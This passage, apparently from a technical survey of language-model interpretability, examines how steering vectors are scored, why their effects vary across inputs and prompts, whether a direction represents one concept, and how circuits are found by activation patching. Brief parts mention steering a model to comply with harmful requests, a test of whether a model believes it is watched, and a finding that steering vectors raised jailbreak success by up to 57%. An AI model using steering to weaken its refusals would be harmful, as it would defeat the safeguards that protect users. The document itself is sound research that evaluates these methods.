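A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, as does a rise from 90% to 95%. Gains can score at most 1, but losses have no such limit. A fall from 90% to 50% scores −4, enough to cancel eight gains of 0.5. A high score isn't always desirable, because for harmful requests the steering was meant to make the model comply.

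The side-effect score, U, depends on which behaviours the researcher tests. Ten is more than most studies check, but a vector could still damage a behaviour that was not tested. For most methods, Siu and colleagues also discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary requests, so the vectors they scored had already passed one check for side effects. Chance also affects the score. Five of the ten behaviours had only 110 test prompts each, and a score near 50% on that many prompts has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Because U adds up the sizes of the changes, chance rises and falls do not cancel out.

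Steering vectors can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at a strength of 2.5. In some pairs of steerable traits, both traits scored over 20 points lower than when steered alone. This never happened in pairs that included a natural trait. Adding two vectors perturbs the model more than adding one, which may explain some of these drops. It doesn't readily explain why pairs with a natural trait had none, since they were steered at the same strength.

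### Trait scores at a fixed level of coherence

Comparing two methods at the same strength is unfair, because one may be closer to the point where the text turns to nonsense. Heyman and Vandeputte instead compare how much of the trait each method produces when the replies are equally coherent.

One judge scores the replies for the trait and another for coherence, both on a scale to 100. The search for the right strength starts midway between 0 and 10. If the replies are more coherent than the target of 80, the next attempt is stronger, and otherwise it is weaker, with the range halving each time. The final score comes from the two attempts closest to the target on either side. If T₁ and C₁ are the trait and coherence scores just above it, and T₂ and C₂ those just below, then

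T₈₀ = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (C₁ − 80)/(C₁ − C₂).

Suppose one steering strength gives a trait score of 60 at coherence 84, and a slightly higher one gives 72 at coherence 78. The target coherence of 80 is two-thirds of the way from 84 to 78, so the interpolated trait score is two-thirds of the way from 60 to 72, which is 68.

This removes one problem with units. If a researcher doubles the vector's length, the search returns half the strength and the score stays the same. The table gives some of Heyman and Vandeputte's results, averaged over the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

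| Steering method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Vector trained to make the desired replies more likely, one layer | 64.8 | 87.7 | 70.9 |
| Strength set for each token, trained to imitate instructions, one layer | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |
| Same strength at every token, trained to imitate instructions, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

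For Llama-3.2-3B, the score ranges from 46.1 to 91.8 among methods that steer a single layer, and steering all layers raises it to 98.9. Since the model, the traits and the required coherence are the same each time, the score reflects the method as well as the model.

The method even changes which model looks easiest to steer. Qwen2.5-7B scores at least 25 points more than either Llama model with difference of means, but lower than both when the strength is set for each token. Heyman and Vandeputte did not search for the best layer in Llama-3.2-3B, which might have lowered its score for difference of means. That can't explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, for which they used the layers that Chen and colleagues had found most effective.

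The scores also depend on how coherent the answers must be. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the coherence that each model reaches when it simply follows instructions. At that level, difference of means scores 28.9 on Llama-3.2-3B and 34.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the gap between the two models disappears. The coherence score is itself flawed, because the judge's instructions reserve full marks for answers with no hallucinations, and hallucinating is one of the three traits. A method that produces that trait may therefore lose coherence points.

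High scores are stronger evidence than low ones, because a low score shows only that one method failed. A score of 91.8 shows that steering can bring out these traits in Llama-3.2-3B while its replies stay readable, even though difference of means scored only 46.1. To claim that a model resists a harmful trait, a developer would need low scores from the strongest methods available, and a better method could still disprove the claim.

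## Whether steering numbers hold across inputs and prompts

A steerability score is usually an average over many inputs, so it can be positive even if steering does nothing on some inputs and pushes the model the wrong way on others. Suppose a test makes a model choose between answers A and B, one of which flatters the user. The table gives invented results for two vectors on six questions. Each number is how much steering changes the flattering answer's lead, which is its logit minus the other answer's logit.

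| Question about | Flattering answer | Vector 1 | Vector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a poem | B | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| an essay | B | +0.9 | +3.5 |
| a song | B | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| a business plan | A | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| a photograph | A | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| a speech | A | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| **Average** | | **+1.0** | **+1.0** |

Vector 1 has much the same effect in every case. Vector 2 has no effect on the business plan and makes flattery less likely for the photograph and the speech. It makes flattery more likely only where the flattering answer is B, so it may be pushing the model towards the letter B as well as towards flattery.

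### Forty behaviours, one input at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how steering effects vary from one input to the next. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set covered one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. For each model and set, they built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour over the alternative. They defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting line through those points, and calculated it for single inputs as well as for the average.

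For every behaviour, the effect of steering varied widely across inputs and was negative for some. Tan and colleagues call an input anti-steerable when steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. But the effects of some of these vectors fell into two clusters, well away from the middle, so these vectors had a marked influence whose direction depended on the question.

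Steering an anti-steerable input does not necessarily change the model's answer. If the intended answer starts with a lead of 5 and steering reduces that lead by 1.5, the model still prefers it. The slope measures how much steering shifts the lead, so a study that counts changed answers instead could find fewer failures.

Whether the intended answer was labelled A or B explained a large part of the spread for some behaviours. Steering worked better with B for one behaviour and with A for another. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes". The letter bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had made each letter the intended answer equally often when they built the vectors, which should have cancelled out any push towards a letter in the average. For other behaviours, most of the spread remained unexplained.

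One possible cause is that different inputs need different steering strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. That could explain small effects and garbled text, but it doesn't readily explain why moderate steering would move the answer in the wrong direction.

The behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the behaviours ranked in the same order in both. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A low score for one model may therefore be due more to the questions than to the model.

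### The same vector under a changed prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the instructions change. They built vectors under a plain system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and then added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are watching it, one such sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans." In a harder version, the system prompt used to build the vector encouraged the behaviour while the user's message in the test discouraged it, or vice versa.

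Behaviours that were steerable under the original prompt mostly remained so under the changed prompts. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This is encouraging, but a rank correlation only compares orderings, and would still be 1 if every score had halved. On average the scores fell, particularly for Qwen.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation between the gap in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If the relationship holds, it is inconvenient for developers, who often want steering where the model's usual behaviour differs from what they want.

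### Do the training pairs agree?

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for signs in the activations used to build a vector that the vector will be unreliable. It covers 36 sets of questions of the same kind and only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

The first warning sign is low **directional agreement**. Directional agreement is the average cosine of the angle between the steering vector v and each training pair's difference dᵢ:

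A = (1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ·v)/(‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖).

The average cosine between the differences and their mean, v, is 1 when every difference points the same way. In the report's worked example, the differences are (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2), so v is (2, 0, 1). The first cosine is 4/(2 × √5), or about 0.89, and the second is 6/(√8 × √5), or about 0.95. Their average is about 0.92.

That figure is inflated because each difference is compared with an average that includes it. Two differences of equal length at right angles would score 0.71, even though they have nothing in common. With n such differences the score is 1/√n, or 0.06 for 250 pairs. Directional agreement is therefore comparable only between vectors built from similar numbers of pairs.

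Real differences vary much more in direction than those in the example. Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, so their average is short. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and over four times as long for the least steerable. These ratios imply average cosines of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

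### Do the two groups overlap?

The other warning sign is low **separability**, which concerns how far the activations with and without the behaviour overlap along the steering vector. Braun projects both groups onto the vector and computes the discriminability index

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the two groups and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean, so d′ measures the gap between the groups in units of their typical spread.

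In the worked example, the flattering texts have projections of 1.79 and 3.13, and the frank ones have projections of 0 and 0.45. The gap between the averages is 2.24 and the typical spread is 0.5, so d′ is about 4.5. Doubling the vector's length doesn't change d′, so d′ avoids one of the problems with raw projections.

Across the 36 behaviours, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with all three of Braun's measures of success: the behaviour's steerability rank, the average effect and the share of anti-steerable inputs. Behaviours with higher agreement and clearer separation tended to have larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Braun's explanation is that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well. Braun acknowledges that these correlations do not prove the cause.

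Braun also trained classifiers on the activations and found directions along which the two groups barely overlapped, even for behaviours that steer badly. This is weak evidence that the model distinguishes the groups, because he measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations he used for training. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with so many more dimensions than points, a classifier can almost always find a direction that separates the groups, even if the labels are random.

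### Seven ways of writing the training prompts

None of the seven kinds of training prompt that Braun compared produced reliable steering vectors. The prompts used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. All seven kinds had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test inputs. For single behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

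Vectors built from the same questions but with different kinds of prompt were often very different, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. They agreed much less consistently on individual inputs, where some pairs were negatively correlated. An evaluator could therefore get a repeatable ranking of behaviours from these vectors, but could not rely on them to identify the questions on which a model is easy to steer.

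Steering vectors also depend on the number of training pairs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs varied enough to hide any real differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors for the same prompt type were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

Adding instructions to the prompts made the training differences agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set for most behaviours. But the vectors steered no more reliably, probably because every pair contrasted the same two instructions, so the differences shared the instructions whether or not they shared the behaviour. Directional agreement can therefore help compare behaviours under one kind of prompt, but rewriting the prompts to raise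 it may not make steering more reliable.

Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't solve it. The comparison only partly supports this, because all seven kinds of prompt used the same underlying questions. It therefore can't rule out a possibility that Tan and colleagues had raised, that some of the datasets are too small or of poor quality.

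### Screening vectors before use

Both predictors use only the activations that went into the vector, so a researcher can compute them before steering anything. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose the layer, testing five behaviours in three newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B. A full search of 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour. Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15 runs, and in multiple-choice tests it achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. In free text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector.

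The same measure was much less useful for single inputs. Hundia and colleagues checked whether an activation's position along the steering direction predicted whether steering would succeed on that input. It did in multiple-choice tests for behaviours with high d′, but the results in free text were inconsistent. So d′ can help a researcher reject a vector or choose a layer, but it can't guarantee that steering will work on a given input.

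*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested a simpler measure, the size of the average difference between positive and negative examples, and found no meaningful relationship with steering quality across 50 behaviours. This doesn't directly contradict Braun's result, because d′ divides the difference by the spread. A large difference is of little use if the groups are so spread out that they overlap.

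A vector can pass these checks without representing the concept it is labelled with, because length, or any other unintended difference between the two sets of texts, can also make the pairs agree closely and the groups separate cleanly. For example, in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from descriptions of social behaviour, with A standing for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". With those letters, steering raised the intended answer's lead in log-probability by 4.63 on average and moved every test pair in the intended direction.

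Gao and colleagues then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering still raised the lead of the originally intended letter by 3.00, while the lead of the intended meaning fell by 0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in all five reassignments. But on another dataset about social norms, the vectors followed meaning more than letters. On the first dataset, the vectors were perfectly consistent across inputs, so reporting only that consistency would have been misleading. Two vectors can also have the same effect while pointing in different directions, which makes it even harder to tell what either one represents.

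### What to report with a steering score

A steering score should come with the distribution of effects over inputs, or at least the share of inputs that moved the wrong way and the size of those movements. It should also break the effects down by any irrelevant feature that might influence them, such as the letter of the answer. For Vector 2 in the invented table, the average effect is +3.3 where the flattering answer is B and −1.3 where it is A, so the effect depends on the letter. The number of inputs also matters. If a third of 50 test questions move the wrong way, the margin of error on that share is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 500 questions.

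The report should include the effect of random vectors of the same length, because any large enough push can disturb a model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo away from story content labelled "social". At the highest strength, this reduced social content by about 33 percentage points compared with no steering, while a random direction reduced it by about 8. Most of the effect therefore depended on the direction, but comparing only with the unsteered model would have overstated how much. The paper used only one random direction, which it describes as a limited control, while Gao and colleagues averaged five.

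*Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found that rotating them within a randomly chosen plane had little or no effect in five of six models. Because the result varies between models, each study needs its own random control.

Researchers should also report how the score changes when they reword the instructions, reassign the answer letters, or use a system prompt that encourages the opposite behaviour. If a vector is meant for conversation, they should test it on open-ended replies too, because Gao and colleagues found that these can lead to different conclusions about what steering does than multiple-choice scores.

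## Whether a steering direction stands for one concept

A vector can make a model flatter people on every kind of question without being the direction the model itself uses to represent flattery. In 2024, a researcher writing as jacob g w reported that several steering vectors could produce very similar behaviours in a language model even though they were all at right angles to one another.

Very different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's behavior. Suppose that adding a vector raises a flattery score by the sum of the vector's first two entries. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, and each raises the score by one. So does (0.5, 0.5, 7), because the third entry has no effect. A researcher who tries one of these vectors and sees the score rise learns that the vector works, but not where the model represents flattery.

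In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the much more general argument that researchers cannot identify a unique steering vector from a model's outputs, even if they can read and change the activations at the steered layer.

### The argument for many equivalent vectors

The first premise is local linearity. For a given prompt, let o(α) be the list of logits when the researcher adds αv. If the push is small,

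o(α) ≈ o(0) + αJv.

J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every entry of the activation. Each number in it is the rate at which one logit changes as one entry of the activation increases. The dot product of each row with v is the change in that token's logit per unit of strength. The formula approximates the model's response as a straight line, so its error grows roughly with the square of α.

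The second premise is that some directions v₀ change none of the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. These directions form the null space of J. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "king" and "queen", and their rows in J are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1). Both rows have 0 as their second entry, so (0, 1, 0) changes neither logit and is in the null space.

The conclusion follows in one line:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

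Adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves its effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have the same effect. Testing them at other strengths can't distinguish them as long as the linear approximation holds.

The algebra is right, but the second premise is doubtful. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same output for every prompt. The Jacobian and its null space change with the prompt. If only the direction (0, 1, 0) leaves the output unchanged on one prompt, and only (0, 0, 1) does on another, no direction leaves it unchanged on both. The proof takes v₀ from the null space of J as if J were the same for every prompt. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the null spaces for many prompts might still share some directions, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

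Even for a single prompt, J may have no null space. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives J 50,000 rows, while an activation has perhaps 4,000 entries, so v₀ would have to be at right angles to all 50,000 rows. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that J could in theory have full rank, in which case every direction would have some effect. They therefore rely on effective rank, which counts only the directions whose effect exceeds a small fraction, such as 1%, of the strongest direction's effect. The remaining directions still have weak effects, so a long enough push along one of them changes the output. On this reading, many vectors have nearly the same effect, provided that they don't differ by too much.

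They estimate the effective rank at about 60 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, which would leave most directions inert. But they computed these numbers from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. A model might react strongly to a direction along which its activations rarely move, so low variation doesn't show that a direction is inert. The sample size also caps the estimate, because with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 independent directions in any model.

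Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they did not directly verify that the two kinds of null space coincide. A direct check may be feasible for small models. Makwana made steering vectors by reversing a Jacobian lens, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, had already published such a lens for Qwen3-1.7B. The check would also have to cover tokens after the next one. A push that doesn't change the next token's logits could still affect later ones, because attention heads carry information forward from the steered position.

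### Tests with random directions

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they made a difference-of-means vector, v, from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer of each model. They then added both v and a random vector at right angles to it, and compared the two sets of replies on 100 new prompts. Classifiers, small models that other people had trained to label text, scored the replies for each trait.

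The measure of difference is Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat two groups as equivalent when d is below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, every average was below 0.2, and the overall averages were 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 100 independent replies in each group, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11. So, if the replies were independent, the classifiers detected little or no effect from the random vectors.

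Two further tests by Venkatesh and Kurapath gave less clear results. With 50 random directions per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, and reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test of whether the result holds when the topic or genre changes, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar kind of prompt, which is usually considered a medium to large difference. They attribute this to the high variance of the classifiers' scores on these traits, but d is the gap divided by the spread of the scores, so higher variance should make d smaller for a given gap.

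A more basic problem is that the random vectors had length one, while v kept whatever length the subtraction gave it. If v had length 10, adding a vector of length one at right angles to it would turn v by less than six degrees, and the experiment would compare v with a near copy of itself.

An appendix avoids this by using random vectors of the same length as v and measuring the logits directly. The table shows how far steering with v moved the next-token logits from their unsteered values, and how much further adding the random vector to v moved them.

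| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: random vector added | Llama: steering | Llama: random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the random vectors moved the logits about as much as steering did, whereas a vector in the null space would have moved them by about zero.

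Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data as support for their claim. They divide the movement caused by the added vector by the distance between the outputs of steering with v and steering with a random vector instead. The ratio came out between 0.47 and 0.73, and they conclude that additions at right angles to v disrupt the output less than random directions do. But the second comparison removes v as well as introducing a random vector. If each vector moves the logits a distance a, in unrelated directions, then the added vector causes a movement of a, and the two separately steered outputs are √2 × a apart by Pythagoras' theorem. The ratio is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, even without a null space. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are mostly lower because the random vectors moved its logits less than steering did, though still 54% to 84% as far.

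Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared extraction methods without relying on random vectors, by measuring each difference-of-means vector against the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and d was below 0.2 in eight of the ten cases. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. They describe these two vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions and having equivalent effects.

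A cosine of −0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 123 degrees, so "nearly opposite" is too strong. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. If the calculation had returned the same component with its sign reversed, the cosine would have been +0.54, and at small strengths that vector should have pushed sentiment the other way. It is hard to see how v could be equivalent to both the component and its reverse, unless neither had much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but their tables don't show how large that shift was, because they compare steered replies only with other steered replies.

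A weaker version of the claim holds even without a null space: many different vectors can change the average trait score, which most steering studies report, by the same amount. Adding a small multiple α of a steering vector v changes that score by α(g·v), where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Any other vector with the same dot product with g has the same effect on the score. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this is one condition, and it leaves the vector free to vary in the other 4,095. Keeping the scores of 100 test prompts separate adds at most 100 conditions. Recording all the logits would narrow the choice far more, but few studies use them to choose between vectors. So it is unsurprising that the vectors Braun and colleagues built from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions and still had a positive effect on average.

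### Good steering does not fix the reading

This matters more for measuring a trait than for changing it. If the second entry of an activation had no effect on the output, the vector (2, 1, 1) would steer exactly as well as the flattery vector (2, 0, 1) from the worked example. A text with the activation (1, 2, 1) has a dot product of 3 with (2, 0, 1) and 5 with (2, 1, 1). Another text, with the activation (2, 0, 0), has a dot product of 4 with both. The second text therefore scores as more flattering than the first on (2, 0, 1) but less flattering on (2, 1, 1). Dividing by the vectors' lengths does not remove this disagreement, and no steering experiment could settle it.

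How serious this problem is depends on how ordinary activations vary. If the second entry were 2 for every text, switching vectors would add 2 to every dot product and leave the comparisons between texts unchanged. The directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath count as inert are harmless in this way, because they chose directions along which activations barely vary. Problems arise when texts differ a lot along a direction that doesn't affect the trait score, such as, perhaps, a direction that tracks a text's topic.

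A given set of texts produces exactly one difference of means, so the calculation of a steering vector is unambiguous. However, showing that adding the vector causes flattery does not show that the projection along it measures flattery. A researcher has to test the second claim separately, by comparing the projections of unsteered replies with independent ratings.

The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that best steers the model. If Astra's loop direction had already been the best detector of looping in Qwen, the separate sensing vector that Wang and colleagues trained should have improved detection little.

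### One direction, four tasks

A single direction can also have several unrelated effects, as Hewitt's four-task vector from November 2026 shows. He trained the vector together with four strengths at which to apply it, so that each strength steers the model towards one task and not the others. One task was to write with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, and whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

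These results contradict both "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition", the two parts of the linear representation hypothesis in Anthropic's notes.

A single steering vector can affect different tasks at different strengths, for example through neurons that respond only above a threshold. Suppose that, at steering strength α, one neuron in a later layer has activity max(0, α − 1) and another has activity max(0, α − 3). Suppose also that the first task depends on the first neuron's activity minus twice the second's, and the second task depends only on the second neuron's activity. At α = 2, the first task receives a signal of 1 and the second receives 0. At α = 5, the first receives 4 − 4 = 0 and the second receives 2. Training can search for a vector that exploits thresholds like these.

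Such thresholds also limit the argument for equivalent vectors, which relies on effects growing in proportion to steering strength. Two vectors that have the same effects at low strength may have quite different effects at high strength. Thresholds also make projections harder to interpret, because if a direction represents one concept at a projection of 2 and another at 5, a rise from 2 to 5 is not an increase in any single concept.

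Vectors made in the usual way can behave much more regularly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering a model and giving it examples in the prompt as two ways of changing how strongly it believes in a concept, such as a persona it should adopt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, says that

log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + weight of the evidence.

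In this account, steering changes the first term on the right, and examples add to the second. Suppose the log odds of a persona start at −4 and each example adds 1. The persona reaches even odds after four examples, or after two if steering adds 2 at the start. Because probability follows an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise, the persona should appear quite suddenly as examples accumulate, and steering should change how many examples that takes.

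The formula predicted behaviour very well in five sets of persona tests. This is evidence that, for these vectors and over the strengths tested, steering more strongly produced more of the same effect. It can't show that the model represents the persona along that vector, because another vector with the same effect on behaviour would fit the formula equally well.

### Are trained vectors unnatural?

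One objection to Hewitt's experiments is that gradient descent searched for vectors with strange effects and may have found ones that exploit quirks no ordinary text would trigger. Difference-of-means vectors seem more natural because they come from the model's own activations on ordinary writing.

Hewitt anticipated this and disagrees. He sees no reason to call averages of activations, or the directions an autoencoder finds, more natural than trained vectors. Trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects themselves. For example, work by Engels and others, which he cites on a different point, found that models arrange the days of the week in a ring. The average of all seven days would lie in the middle of the ring, which doesn't correspond to any day. He writes that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should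 define naturalness formally and show that the definition avoids his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may well exist.

Hewitt also responds to a 2026 post by Africa, which offers intuitions for why difference-of-means vectors should work and argues partly from their naturalness. He thinks the intuition has some merit, but replies that these vectors don't work particularly well compared with trained ones, and that adding them doesn't necessarily produce a natural intervention.

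Comparing performance works well if the aim is control. For measurement, it matters more whether the model uses the direction without steering. Difference of means has a modest advantage here, because adding the vector at strength 1 moves an activation by about the difference between activations on real frank and flattering texts. This advantage probably disappears at strength 5.

The usual derivation of the method can't settle the dispute, because it takes the linear hypothesis for granted. *Steering large language models*, a tutorial, writes the average activation of each group as a vector for the concept plus a remainder that both groups share:

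μ₁ = z₁ + μᵣ and μ₂ = z₂ + μᵣ, so μ₂ − μ₁ = z₂ − z₁.

This isolates the concept only if activations really are sums of this kind and the remainders really are equal.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one example that also worked on many other inputs. A vector that exploited an oddity of one prompt would be unlikely to transfer like that, so training doesn't always produce such vectors. How a researcher found a vector is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it, and its behaviour on new inputs, at strengths that ordinary activations reach, is a better one.

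The individual neuron is one possible starting point for the definition Hewitt asks for. Training fixes the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, so it doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects when judged by its inputs, but it makes the same contribution each time.

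In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These findings were not presented as a definition of naturalness, and a trait such as flattery probably involves many neurons. Even making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A definition would still have to specify which of the many possible combinations of neurons count as natural.

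### Searching a vector for its concept

If a steering vector encodes a concept, another method of finding concepts should detect it there. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used this idea for a statistical test of the linear representation hypothesis. He broke each steering vector down into the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. The intended feature was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

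This result is stark, but either of the test's two instruments, the steering vector and the autoencoder, could be at fault. A difference-of-means vector is a difference between activations, so it may be unlike any activation the autoencoder was trained on. The labels on the autoencoder's features may also be wrong. The test gives good reason not to name a vector after the behaviour it causes. It is weaker evidence that the model has no direction for the concept, since a method can miss a direction that exists.

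A concept with one name may also correspond to several directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of making steering vectors in four open-weight models. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A researcher who built a "risk-taking vector" from questionnaire answers could therefore measure accurately how a model describes itself and still learn little about the risks it takes.

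The opposite problem is that one vector can affect several things, and this happens with ordinary vectors as well as Hewitt's specially trained ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested how vectors made for various behaviours affect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate of these attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The paper attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the directions involved in refusing. A researcher can check for such overlap before using a vector by computing its cosine with the refusal direction. This check only works for directions that somebody has already found, and a small cosine does not rule out a shared effect, since two vectors at right angles can still do the same thing.

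## Circuits and how they are found

Adding a steering vector at one layer can make a model flatter people more, but this doesn't show the steps by which the unsteered model gets from a weak poem to a reply full of praise. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to trace those steps through the model's parts.

### The model as a graph

Researchers first describe the model as a computational graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes are the parts that compute something, usually the attention heads and each layer's small network of neurons, called an MLP. Nodes pass information through the residual stream, so an edge runs from each node to each later one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its heads alone make 144 nodes, with 9,504 edges between heads in different layers.

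A circuit is a subgraph of the model, a set of nodes and edges responsible for one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran a circuit on its own by disabling every attention head outside it. Setting those heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual level of those outputs. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences. For example, if a head outputs 9 for one name and 11 for another, replacing both with 10 removes information about which name the sentence contained while preserving the fact that it contained one.

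An attention head does two separate jobs, and the difference between them matters for the rest of this section. It computes a query at the current token and a key at every token up to that point. The dot products of the query with the keys, put through the softmax function, give a set of weights that add up to one. This half is the QK circuit, and it determines which tokens the head reads from. The other half, the OV circuit (for output and value), determines what the head copies from them. If aⱼ is the weight on token j and xⱼ is the activation there, the head adds

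Σⱼ aⱼWxⱼ

to the residual stream. W is a fixed table of numbers that turns an activation into whatever this head copies.

### Patching one activation

Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Activation patching is the standard way to find the parts of the model responsible.

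In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original sentence, saves every activation, and subtracts the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Suppose this logit difference is 3.5. In the corrupted run, she changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer is "John" and the logit difference is, say, −3.5. She then runs the corrupted sentence again, but replaces one head's output at one token with the output she saved from the clean run. The later layers recompute everything that depends on that output. If the logit difference rises to −1.4, the replacement has recovered 2.1 of the 7 points between the two runs, or 30%.

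In symbols, the effect of a node u is

m(corrupted run with u from the clean run) − m(corrupted run),

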